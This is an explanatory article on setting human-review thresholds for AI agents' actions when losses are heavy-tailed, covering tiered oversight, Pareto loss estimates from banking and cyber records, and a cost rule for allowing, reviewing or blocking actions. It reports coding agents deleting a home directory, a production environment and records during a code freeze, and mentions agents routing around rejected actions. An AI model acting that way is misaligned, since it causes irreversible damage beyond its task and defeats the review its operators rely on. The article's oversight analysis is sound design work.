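# Setting review thresholds for automated actions when harms are heavy-tailed

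## Tiered review and heavy-tailed harm

Tiered review is a way to supervise automated systems that can act without a person approving every step. Software rates the risk of each proposed action. Lower-risk actions run immediately, while higher-risk ones wait for a reviewer, usually a person, to approve or reject them. Vendors now recommend tiered review for AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them run commands, send messages, move money or change settings. Nobody can review everything a busy agent does, so someone has to decide how risky an action must be to require review.

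Reviewing only the actions that look dangerous is hard to fault as a policy when harms are roughly similar in size. The policy is much harder to judge when a few rare disasters make up most of the total loss, because a disaster can begin with an action that looked routine, and the vast majority of actions look routine.

### The path of one action

An action is one step that the system is about to carry out, such as a command, a payment or a configuration change. For example, a retailer's agent that is clearing old records from a customer database issues a structured request instead of accessing the database directly. *AgentTrust* (2026), a design for intercepting such requests, defines an action by seven items: its category (such as a file deletion or a database query), the tool, a description in ordinary language, the parameters, the raw command text, an optional session identifier and the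 time.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a page of guidance for customers of Amazon's cloud service, sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. "Autonomous" actions are low-risk and reversible, and run without review. "Notify" actions carry medium risk and also run, but the operator is told about them. "Approve" actions are high-risk or irreversible and need a person's explicit consent. The customer writes this classification as machine-readable policy, and a gateway between the agent and its tools applies it before any action runs. Looking up old records would probably count as autonomous, while permanently deleting them would need approval because it is irreversible.

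The deletion stops at the gateway. An automated filter first rejects any action that breaks a fixed policy, leaving the ambiguous cases for the reviewer. The reviewer sees a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and a history of the agent's actions so far. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default (here, presumably, keeping the records). Either way, the system logs who decided, when and why.

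The main difficulty in tiered review is rating the risk. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends rating each tool low, medium or high according to whether it can write or only read, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. This is easy to do, but it gives a refund tool the same rating whether the refund is $5 or $50,000. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a finer method that scores each call. The score depends on the kind of action, and it rises if the action involves sensitive resources, if untrusted text appears to have influenced the agent, if the chain of delegated authority has gaps, or if the agent departs from its usual behaviour. Some prohibitions apply regardless of the score, such as a ban on sending personal data to an outside domain without approval.

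An action may also need human review for reasons other than the size of the potential harm. Under the criteria in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a call goes to a human if a safety-critical detail is missing, if the authority for the call is hearsay, or if several records fit the description and the agent's memory doesn't show which one the user meant.

Review schemes vary, but a few quantities are enough to work out where the line should lie. The *risk score* is a number assigned to an action before it runs and meant to rank it by danger. The *review threshold* is the score at which an action moves from the *low tier*, where actions run without individual review, to the *high tier*, where they wait for a reviewer's decision. "Notify" actions belong in the low tier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which the user may get a brief window, such as 30 seconds, to cancel,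 but the action goes ahead if the user is looking elsewhere.

AWS does not specify the probability or sum of money at which an action stops being low risk. OpenAI lists "large refunds" among the actions that call for human oversight but does not say how large, so the operator has to set the threshold in both cases.

### How lopsided the volumes are

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives the best public picture of what agents do. The study used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, and about 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

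Both figures are uncertain because they rely on labels that Claude assigned. The researchers validated the labels against internal data where they could, but privacy rules kept them from inspecting the underlying records. They found that Claude sometimes reported a human who was not there, but was nearly always right when it reported none. They therefore treat their estimates of human involvement as an upper bound, which means that at least 27% of calls had nobody involved. A person "in the loop in some way" also did not necessarily approve the call before it ran. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does ask for permission, users approve 97% of the prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

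The 0.8% figure has a different weakness, which is that it counts irreversible actions rather than harmful ones. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which usually does no damage, while a reversible change of permissions can expose a database for the hour before someone notices. The sample also covers one provider over a few months, gives extra weight to jobs with many repeated steps, and mixes real work with security tests that Claude could not tell apart from it. The figure is therefore a rough measure of danger, but it is more useful as evidence of how small a share of actions is irreversible. On these figures, an operator who reviewed only irreversible actions would let more than 99 in every 100 actions run without review.

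Whether that division of labour makes sense depends on how harm is spread over the actions, especially how bad the worst ones get.

### Heights and losses

Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* contrasts human heights, which stay close to a typical value, with city populations, which vary far more. Most adults are around 180 cm tall, and the tallest man on record, at 272 cm, was only 4.8 times the height of the shortest. The largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

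Financial losses, like city populations, vary enormously in size. The same agent might issue a mistaken refund that costs a company $20 or wipe a production database and cost it $20 million, a million times as much. A distribution has a *heavy tail* when its extreme values become rare so slowly that a few of them can dominate the total. (*A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) gives the formal condition that the average of e^(sX), where X is the size of the loss, is infinite for every positive s. In effect, the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.) Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses "Mediocristan" for settings where no single observation can change the overall picture once the sample is large, and "Extremistan" for settings where rare events largely determine it.

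The simplest heavy-tailed model is the Pareto law. If m is the smallest harm that counts, the probability that a harm X exceeds some size x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x at or above m.

The exponent α is the *tail index*, and a lower α means a heavier tail. (Newman's exponent describes the density of the distribution and is larger by one.) If m = $100,000 and α = 1.25, about 56 in 1,000 harms exceed $1 million and about 3 in 1,000 exceed $10 million. At every scale, harms ten times as large are about 18 times rarer.

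The mean follows from adding up the tail. Every harm costs at least m, and the area under (m/x)^α beyond m comes to m/(α−1), so

mean = m + m/(α−1) = mα/(α−1), for α above 1.

With the same numbers, the average harm is $100,000 plus $400,000, or $500,000. The median is m × 2^(1/α), about $174,000. The average is nearly three times the median, and only 13% of harms reach it. By Newman's formula for the share of the total that comes from the largest cases, the worst tenth of harms account for 63% of all loss and the worst hundredth for 40%.

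When α is 1 or below, the area under the tail is infinite, and so is the mean. Newman explains that any real record contains finitely many losses and so has a finite average, but that average can't be used to predict the next record's, because occasionally a single new loss outweighs all the losses before it.

*A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) illustrates how strange a heavy-tailed world is by imagining that American heights follow a power law but keep roughly their true average. With α at 1.25 and a mean of 180 cm, the median person would be 63 cm tall, and the tallest in a population of 300 million would be about 2,000 kilometres tall.

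Newman cautions that few real quantities follow the Pareto law over their whole range, and that other skewed distributions, such as the log-normal, can also span several orders of magnitude. Choosing an α for a given kind of loss, or deciding that none fits, requires loss records.

### One big jump

With light tails, an unusually large total tends to come from several moderately large parts. For example, if two men chosen at random have a combined height of 4 metres, they are most likely about 2 metres tall each. It is much less likely that one is 1.8 metres tall and the other 2.2 metres.

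When harms are heavy-tailed, a very large total tends to come from a single harm. Two independent harms from the Pareto law above can total more than $10 million if both exceed $5 million, which has a probability of about 0.00006, or if at least one exceeds $10 million alone, which has a probability of about 0.0063. The second case is some 110 times as likely because the first requires two very unlikely events to coincide, while the tail falls so slowly that doubling the size of one harm reduces its probability much less.

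Probabilists call this the principle of a single big jump. Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary (2005), in *The principle of a single big jump*, study it in random walks with heavy-tailed steps. In its basic form, for n independent harms and a large enough x,

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ≈ n × P(X > x) ≈ P(largest > x).

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) explains that when harms are heavy-tailed, their total has the same magnitude as the largest one, and the others add almost nothing. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) describes the consequence for models of ruin, where small shocks ordinarily must accumulate before they do serious damage, but a single shock is enough in a catastrophe model.

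The approximation applies only to very large totals, and only when the harms are reasonably independent. A middling total can still come from many middling harms. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) gives the extreme case of dependence, in which two variables are always equal. A large total then always consists of two large halves, so the principle fails. An agent that repeats one bad instruction across a thousand accounts comes close to this case.

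### A running example

A fictitious company makes the quantities easier to follow. Its figures are invented, with round numbers for ease of arithmetic, and describe one month.

| | Low tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an action does harm if it runs | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Harmful actions, on average | 1 | 10 |
| Size of one harm | Pareto, minimum $100,000 (mean $500,000 at α = 1.25) | $20,000 on average |
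| Individual review | None | Every action |

A review costs $4 in reviewer time and delay (the *review cost*, c) and stops 80% of the harmful actions that reach it (the *catch rate*, d). A review is worth doing when the expected loss it prevents is larger than c.

The high tier holds about 1% of the company's actions, close to the share that Anthropic classed as irreversible. The company's risk score predicts how often actions do harm reasonably well, since a high-tier action is a thousand times as likely to do harm as a low-tier one. But the example deliberately makes the rare failures in the low tier much more harmful than the common ones in the high tier.

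The low tier runs 1.2 million actions a year, and about twelve of them do harm, at an expected total cost of $6 million. By Newman's formula for the largest value in a sample, the worst of the twelve has an expected cost of $3.4 million, more than half the total. In half of all years, however, the worst harm stays below about $1 million. More than half of the $3.4 million comes from the roughly one year in 27 in which a single action costs over $10 million.

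## What loss records show about the size of rare harms

The running example's minimum harm of $100,000 and tail index of 1.25 are invented, and no record of losses from AI agents is good enough to check them. But banks, insurers and police forces keep records of older kinds of loss, such as rogue trades, failed computer projects and stolen customer data. Many of these losses happened in the kinds of system that agents now operate, so these records are the best available guide. Most published estimates of the tail index for these losses are below 1.25, so the example's tail is not extreme by comparison.

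### Banks' operational losses

Regulators require banks to hold capital against *operational risk*, the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, mention the $6 billion that Société Générale lost to fraudulent trading and the $225 million that Bank of America lost to systems integration failures. A payment that an agent sent to the wrong account would presumably also count as an operational loss.

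In the summer of 2002 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, launched its second collection of data on operational losses, and 89 banks reported more than 47,000 of them. Moscadelli (2004), in *The modelling of operational risk*, pooled the losses by line of business and fitted the tail of each line separately. His method, peaks over threshold, fits a curve only to the losses above some high value. It relies on a theorem that, for a very wide class of distributions, the losses above a high enough value approximately follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto. The family's shape parameter ξ equals 1/α, so a ξ of 1 or more means an infinite mean.

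Moscadelli's estimate of ξ was above 1 in six of the eight business lines. Commercial banking had the heaviest tail, at ξ = 1.39 (α = 0.72), and asset management the lightest, at 0.85 (α = 1.18). The fits use far fewer than the total of 47,000 losses because they include only those above a threshold. In asset management, that was 107 of 1,109 losses. Several of the estimates above 1 could be due to chance. Cirillo and Taleb count three lines in which ξ is significantly above 1, and commercial banking is not among them. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, count two.

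Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, examined how such tails affect risk management. The central difficulty is that a single loss can exceed all the capital a bank has set aside, which they called the "one loss causes ruin problem", a name Cirillo and Taleb borrow. Combining business lines does not reduce the problem, because the line with the heaviest tail dominates the total. The same would be true of an agent with a dozen tools if just one, such as write access to the production database, had an infinite-mean tail.

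Embrechts, in *Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk*, contrasts Moscadelli's results with those of Dutta and Perry (2006), who concluded that extreme value theory, the theory behind peaks over threshold, fails for these losses. They proposed the more flexible g-and-h distribution instead. One of their criteria for a good loss distribution was that it should give realistic capital estimates, so the disagreement was partly about whether banks could use the estimates, as well as how well the distributions fitted the losses.

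### Cyber losses and software outages

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, counted the personal identities lost in 956 events between 2000 and November 2008, mainly in the United States. The largest, an attack on the retailer TJX, exposed more than 90 million. For events above about 70,000 identities, they estimated a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1 by maximum likelihood. Businesses, schools, government agencies and medical institutions all showed the same pattern. With an index this low, total losses grow faster than the number of events, because a longer record tends to include larger events. If events occur at a constant rate, doubling the length of the record multiplies total losses by about 2.6.

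The tail then seems to have become heavier. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) puts the tail index for hacks at 0.6 to 0.7 before 2007 and at 0.3 to 0.4 after 2015. It also finds that the very largest hacks were smaller than a pure Pareto law would predict.

Estimates based on monetary losses vary more. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) estimated a tail index below 0.5 using data from Advisen, a company that sells loss data to insurers. It used the Hill estimator, which takes the largest losses, averages the logarithms of their ratios to the smallest one among them, and inverts the average. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found heavy tails in every risk category and business sector of the Advisen data, but it compared them with the exponential distribution, which is a weak test. Chen and Wang cite two further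 studies with indices of 0.6 to 0.7. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), however, estimated an index of about 1.2, which implies a finite mean, from complaints of cybercrime to the French gendarmerie. Police complaints and insurance databases cover different victims, which may explain part of the gap.

The newest estimate, from Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, covers events that hit several organisations at once. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events. They measured each event by the number of organisations that claimed, adjusted for the number of claims in that year's data. Their tail index is 0.74 (the 1.74 in the paper is the exponent of the density), so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times rarer. They extrapolate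 that an event 100 times the size of the largest one, the MOVEit breach, should happen about every 206 years, but this estimate had a standard deviation of 621 years across their resampled datasets.

Counts of victims or identities probably overstate how heavy-tailed the costs are. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as breaches get larger. If the count has tail index α and cost grows as the count raised to a power k, the tail index of the cost is α/k. An index of 0.7 for identities becomes 1.0 for money if k is 0.7, and 1.4 if k is 0.5. The cost can therefore have a finite mean even when the count does not.

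Records from ordinary insurance show lighter tails. *Weighted and Truncated Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring* (2026) analysed claims collected by the US Insurance Services Office, using estimators that allow for claims whose full size is unknown. Its results correspond to an α of about 2.0 to 2.2. Chen and Wang, who set out to collect examples of infinite means, acknowledge that their choice of examples is subjective and that returns on financial assets typically have finite means.

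| Source | What it measures | Tail index (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Moscadelli | Bank losses in money, eight business lines | 0.72 to 1.18 |
| Maillart and Sornette | Identities lost per event, 2000–2008 | 0.7 |
| *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* | Size of hacks | 0.6–0.7 before 2007, 0.3–0.4 after 2015 |
| *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* | Cyber losses in money | Below 0.5 |
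| *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* | Cybercrime complaints in France | About 1.2 |
| Henderson and colleagues | Organisations hit per event, 2020–2024 | 0.74 |
| *Weighted and Truncated Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring* | US insurance claims in money | 2.0 to 2.2 |

None of these studies fits a tail to the cost of software outages alone. Henderson and colleagues' data include the CrowdStrike outage, with an estimated cost of $1.7 billion, but that is the total for everyone affected, not one operator's loss. The closest findings are about related losses. Chen and Wang report that cost overruns in IT projects can have a tail index of 1 or below. Errors in configuring or implementing IT systems are among the three Advisen categories with the highest average loss, and bad configuration changes are a common cause of outages.

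### Losses caused by AI agents

Nobody appears to have published a distribution of loss sizes fitted to harms from AI agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring such agents, states that systematic claim histories "do not yet exist". It therefore assigns loss sizes by scenario and uses outside records, such as cyber claims, only to check that the amounts are plausible in scale. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates firms' losses from agent failures using calibration constants instead of loss records. The tail of such a simulation depends on its designers' assumptions, so it is not evidence about the tail of real losses.

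*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) infers from incident databases, litigation and usage figures that incidents per unit of AI use seem to be falling while the largest losses are rising. It warns that agents' losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done to control the worst risks. This is a conjecture, not yet supported by a fitted loss distribution.

Incident lists are the remaining source. In October 2026, the Japanese technology site @IT described a list by the software company Docker of serious coding-agent failures between October 2024 and February 2026. One agent, asked to tidy the packages in an old repository, erased the user's home directory. Another, asked to fix a minor bug in an AWS cost-reporting tool, began deleting the production environment to rebuild it, and the tool was down for 13 hours in one Chinese region. A third destroyed more than 1,200 database records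 during a code freeze.

Such a list shows that a routine request can end in serious damage, and which permissions made the damage possible. It is weaker evidence that harm starts with low-scoring actions, because each of these agents deleted something, and a reasonable risk score would rate many deletions high. The list also can't be used to estimate a tail index, since the article gives the damage in hours and records, not money. The probability of harm is unknown too, because nobody knows how many similar actions ran without trouble.

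### Why the fits are disputed

Almost every record leaves out small losses. Banks' databases usually exclude anything below roughly $10,000, and *Estimation of Operational Value-at-Risk in the Presence of Minimum Collection Threshold* (Chernobai, Menn and colleagues, 2010) shows that ignoring this cut-off biases the fitted loss distribution. Maillart and Sornette suspect that their own data also omit small losses. Malware had compromised an estimated 100 to 150 million computers, which should have led to a huge number of tiny identity thefts, but their database has almost none.

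Fitting only the losses above a threshold works if the record is missing only losses below that threshold, but not if the chance of being reported keeps rising with size. Suppose that a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to be recorded. Reporting then multiplies the density by about x^0.3, so a true tail index of 1.25 appears as 0.95, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the mean is infinite. Public lists of AI incidents are especially prone to this error because the worst failures attract the most attention.

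Graphs can mislead too. Taking logarithms of the Pareto law gives

log P(X > x) = α log m − α log x,

which is a straight line with slope −α. It is tempting to plot the losses on logarithmic axes, see a line and read off the index. But other distributions also look straight over a limited range, and the few largest losses scatter widely.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) proposed a stricter test, which Henderson and colleagues applied. The analyst fits a power law by maximum likelihood and measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data. The analyst then draws many artificial datasets from the fitted law, refits each one, and records how often the gap is larger than in the real data. If this happens more than 10% of the time, a power law is plausible. The cyber events passed easily, with larger gaps in 52% of the artificial datasets. Passing only means that the data do not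 rule out a power law, which is weak evidence with only about 150 events.

The main alternative to the power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Henderson and colleagues found that the lognormal fitted slightly better, but the difference was far from significant. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* could not distinguish a lognormal from a Pareto law with an upper limit for the hacks since 2014. Maillart and Sornette tested their power law only against a stretched exponential, so their result does not show whether it fits better than a lognormal.

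A lognormal always has a finite mean, so the choice between it and the Pareto law determines whether the average harm is finite. Yet the two curves can be nearly identical wherever there are data. A lognormal can exactly match the running example's shares of harms above $1 million and above $10 million, but the Pareto law makes a harm above $100 million about three times as likely as the lognormal does, and a harm above $1 billion nearly 40 times as likely. A company with 500 recorded harms would expect fewer than one above $100 million under either curve, so its records would be little help in choosing between them.

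Another objection is that no real loss is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a bank worth $10 billion is equally ruined by a loss of $10 billion or $15 billion. To show how easily such a limit can be missed, they drew 1,000 values from a Pareto law with an index of 0.8, a minimum of 100 and a ceiling of 100 million. The plot looked straight, and the standard fit gave an index of 0.81, which implies an infinite mean. The true mean was 5,940, and the sample average underestimated it at 3,516.

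The *loss cap*, M, is the upper limit on the loss from a single action. A cap makes the mean finite, but when α is below 1, the mean still depends heavily on the cap's value. Using Moscadelli's figures for corporate finance, Cirillo and Taleb found that halving the assumed cap from 100 billion to 50 billion lowered the average of the worst 1% of losses by 13%. Chen and Wang grant that the world's money is finite but defend infinite-mean models because they often fit better, and they warn that adding a cap can give unstable or misleading results. The sensible compromise for someone setting a review threshold is to keep the heavy tail and state the cap openly, so that others can challenge it.

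### A range for designers

A designer with no better data can defend any tail index from 0.7 to 2. The lower end is close to the indices for the heaviest bank line and the main counts of cyber victims, and the upper end comes from ordinary insurance claims. An index below 1 needs to be paired with a loss cap. The running example's 1.25 is slightly above the indices for the French complaints and asset management, the lightest tails in the bank and cyber records, so a designer who used 1.25 alone would be leaning towards optimism. The Advisen estimate below 0.5 is a reason to test still heavier tails where a single action could threaten the whole company.

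The range applies only loosely to agents. Data thieves try to take as much as they can, whereas an agent that makes a mistake usually has no such aim, which could make the tail of its harms lighter. On the other hand, an agent can repeat a mistake faster than any employee.

The records also list losses by event, but a review threshold applies to individual actions. A trading fraud can involve many trades, and a designer who attributes the whole loss to one of them will overestimate how much a single review could save. A tail index also describes only the losses above the point where the fit begins. In asset management, that was about one recorded loss in ten, so the example's harm rate of 1 in 100,000 must refer only to large harms.

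Finally, most of these records pool organisations of very different sizes, so the pooled tail doesn't describe the risk to any single organisation. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest breaches grow roughly as S^1.3, where S is the number of employees. Organisation sizes follow a power law with an index near 1, so size differences alone would produce a tail index of about 1/1.3, or 0.77, close to the 0.7 they observed. They infer that once attackers are inside an organisation, a large theft is about as likely as a small one, up to the limit of what the organisation holds. An agent with write access to a customer table may be in a similar position, since a command with a missing condition can delete every row as easily as a single row. For that kind of action, the size of the table is a better guide to the likely harm than a tail index estimated from other companies' losses.

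## The rule for when a review is worth its cost

An operator can decide whether to review an action from its expected loss, the review cost and the catch rate. If the operator can also refuse the action outright, the action's value matters too.

### The break-even harm

Let L be the expected loss of an action given its risk score, which is the probability of harm multiplied by the average size of the harm. If the action runs without review, the company expects to lose L. If a reviewer checks it first, the company pays c and still bears the harm that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is

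c + (1 − d)L.

Review is the cheaper option when this is less than L. Subtracting (1 − d)L from both sides gives c < dL, so the company should review the action when

L > c/d.

If a review costs $4 (c) and catches 80% of harmful actions (d), the *break-even harm*, c/d, is $5. This is higher than the $4 cost because the reviewer misses one harmful action in five.

A high-tier action in the running example has a 1 in 100 chance of doing $20,000 of harm, so its expected loss is $200. Reviewing it prevents $160 of loss on average, 40 times what the review costs. A low-tier action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing $500,000 of harm, so its expected loss is $5, which equals the break-even harm. The company would therefore do equally well reviewing all low-tier actions or none, even though nearly all of them are harmless.

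### Blocking as a third option

Some actions are too risky to run even after a review. Suppose that an action is worth $50 to the company if it runs. Blocking it costs $50 for certain, while reviewing it costs $4 plus the 20% of the expected loss that gets past the reviewer. Blocking is therefore better when

0.2L + 4 > 50,

which means an expected loss above $230. The company should allow the action below $5, review it between $5 and $230, and block it above $230.

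| Expected loss (L) | Cost of allowing | Cost of reviewing | Cost of blocking | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2 | $4.40 | $50 | Allow |
| $20 | $20 | $8 | $50 | Review |
| $200 | $200 | $44 | $50 | Review |
| $500 | $500 | $104 | $50 | Block |

For an action worth v, the upper threshold is (v − c)/(1 − d). The range worth reviewing shrinks as v falls and disappears when v reaches c/d. An action worth less than $5 therefore never justifies a $4 review, however dangerous it is, and the company should allow or block it without review.

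The upper threshold is also far more sensitive to the catch rate. If reviewers stop 70% of harmful actions instead of 80%, the lower threshold rises only from $5 to $5.71, but the upper one falls from $230 to $153. At the lower catch rate, the company should block a $50 action with an expected loss of $200 instead of reviewing it. An operator who overestimates its reviewers will make its most expensive mistakes on the riskiest actions, by approving some that it should have refused.

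### What the rule assumes

The arithmetic assumes that reviewers never reject a harmless action. If each action is worth $50 and reviewers wrongly reject 2% of the harmless ones, the average review costs about $1 more, and the break-even harm rises to $6.25. The arithmetic also leaves out the $50 lost when a reviewer correctly stops a harmful action, but this adds only 40 cents to the average cost of a review when 1 action in 100 is harmful.

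The rule also holds only if reviewers catch large and small harms at the same rate. Strictly, it depends on the share of the expected loss that reviewers prevent, not the share of harmful actions they stop. If reviewers stop 80% of harmful actions but miss the worst ones, and so prevent only 40% of the expected loss, the break-even harm doubles to $10.

The rule treats each action separately and assumes that a review has a fixed cost and doesn't affect later actions. The last assumption fails if an agent responds to a rejection by trying another way to get the same result, because the review may then only delay the harm.

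The rule treats a certain loss of $5 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $500,000 as equally bad. That is reasonable for a company that can absorb a $500,000 loss. A company that would go bankrupt from that loss should pay more than the expected $5 to avoid the risk, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

### Where the rule comes from

The idea of handing over doubtful cases comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) described a system that either identifies a character or rejects it if the signal is ambiguous. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rule for rejection, which Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, summarise as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of rejecting. Chow's rejection has a fixed cost and lets no error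 through, so his rule is the review rule with a catch rate of 100%.

With two possible answers, Chow's rule has the machine decline to answer when neither is probable enough. If a rejection causes 0.2 times as much loss as an error, the machine answers only when the probability of one answer is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability makes no difference once it is above the threshold. Similarly, the company doesn't need to know whether an action's expected loss is $50 or $150, since it should review the action either way.

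*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which is impossible in practice. This matters little for actions far from a threshold, but the running example's low tier is exactly on one, so a small error in the estimate could reverse the decision for 100,000 actions a month.

An operator may also be unable to put a price on a review. Franc and his co-authors studied two alternatives. One fixes the share of cases the machine must handle and minimises the risk on those cases. The other fixes the acceptable risk and has the machine handle as many cases as possible. They proved that both lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's, a single cut-off on expected loss. A company that can do 1,000 reviews a month should therefore review the 1,000 actions with the highest expected loss. It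 can identify them by ranking the actions correctly, without estimating each loss in dollars.

#### Medicine

Doctors can withhold treatment, order a test or treat immediately, much as an operator can allow, review or block an action. Pauker and Kassirer started with the case in which no further test is available, in work that *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* dates to 1975. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds

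1/(1 + B/H),

where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. If blocking an action prevents a $20,000 harm but wastes $50 when the action is harmless, the same formula gives a threshold of 1 in 401, or an expected loss of about $50.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a test to the choice between treating and withholding treatment. The doctor should withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold, treat above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test in between. A review likewise splits the $50 threshold for blocking an action into a $5 threshold for reviewing it and a $230 threshold for blocking it without review.

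The lower threshold arises for different reasons in medical testing and in the running example. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas in which the test itself is free, so the only reason not to test everyone is that some healthy people would test positive and receive treatment. In the running example, reviewers raise no false alarms, and the lower threshold comes entirely from the $4 cost. Real reviews cost money and also raise false alarms. De Rooij and colleagues warn that a test with a substantial cost or risk may not be worth doing even between the two thresholds, typically when the probability of disease is just above the lower one.

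Djulbegovic and colleagues also derive a close counterpart of c/d for preventive treatment. They divide the harm the treatment causes by the proportion of bad outcomes it prevents. A drug that seriously harms 4% of patients and prevents 80% of equally serious events is worth giving when the risk without it is above 5%.

Doctors' intuitive thresholds are often far from the calculated ones. De Rooij and colleagues report a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda whose intuitive threshold for treating tuberculosis was 52.5%, while the calculated threshold was between 2.7% and 11.9%. Among 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the intuitive threshold was 25% and the calculated one was between 2.0% and 5.9%. Clinicians may set high thresholds because they feel worse about harming a patient with an unnecessary treatment than about letting a disease do harm. In Rwanda, including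 cost and regret in the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, but in the South Asian study it lowered the threshold slightly, so regret can't account for the whole gap. An operator who sets a review threshold by intuition could easily make a similar mistake, because operators see wasted reviews more often than missed disasters.

Mungan notes in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the clinical model treats a test's accuracy as fixed, although many tests give a reading on a scale and the doctor can choose the cutoff. The best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test, and ignoring this leads to too little testing. This weakness probably carries over to reviews, because reviewers can also be stricter with some actions than with others. A rule that assumes a fixed catch rate may therefore undervalue reviews.

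#### Machine learning and law

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) generalised the principle to any decision with unequal costs. The best choice is the option with the lowest expected cost, even if it is probably the wrong one. It can therefore be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount by approving a legitimate one. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, but a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%, so a single probability threshold would be wrong for most payments.

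Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different starting points. In the running example, the $50 value of an action is a loss when the company blocks it. Also treating it as a gain when the action runs would count the same $50 twice and raise the upper threshold from $230 to $480.

American negligence law makes a similar comparison in the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution whose burden was less than the probability of the harm times its gravity. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies the formula to human oversight of AI and finds that this burden is hard to define. If a hospital uses an AI tool because it detects tumours that doctors can't see, a doctor may be unable to check its output, however much effort they put in. The catch rate in the review rule is then close to zero and the break-even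 harm is very large, so blocking or a different safeguard makes more sense than review.

### When the agent decides whether to ask

An agent can also apply the rule to its own decisions by asking a person when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, model an agent that makes a yes-or-no prediction and then either acts on it or escalates to a human. Escalating costs c_l in human labour, and acting on a wrong prediction costs c_w. If the agent is right with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w, so the agent should escalate when

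p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

This review rule applies when the human reviewer never errs and the expected loss from acting is (1 − p)c_w. If the loss from an error is four times the loss from escalating, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% sure.

The researchers tested how eight language models from the GPT-5, Qwen3.5, Llama and Mistral families behave in practice. The main tasks used records of real decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each case included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for cases of that kind. The model made its prediction, saw it again, and then chose whether to act or escalate.

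The researchers fitted a line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy. They defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 81% for the largest Qwen model and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, so the fitted escalation rate stayed above one half even at 100% accuracy. Neither size nor model family explained the differences.

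None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models had not yet been told how bad an error is compared with an escalation. GPT-5-mini's threshold would suit a task in which an error is about twice as bad as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano's would suit one in which it is about 11 times as bad. But an operator who replaced one model with the other would change how often the agent escalates without changing any policy. Newer models have since replaced several of the eight, so the variation among them matters more than the individual figures.

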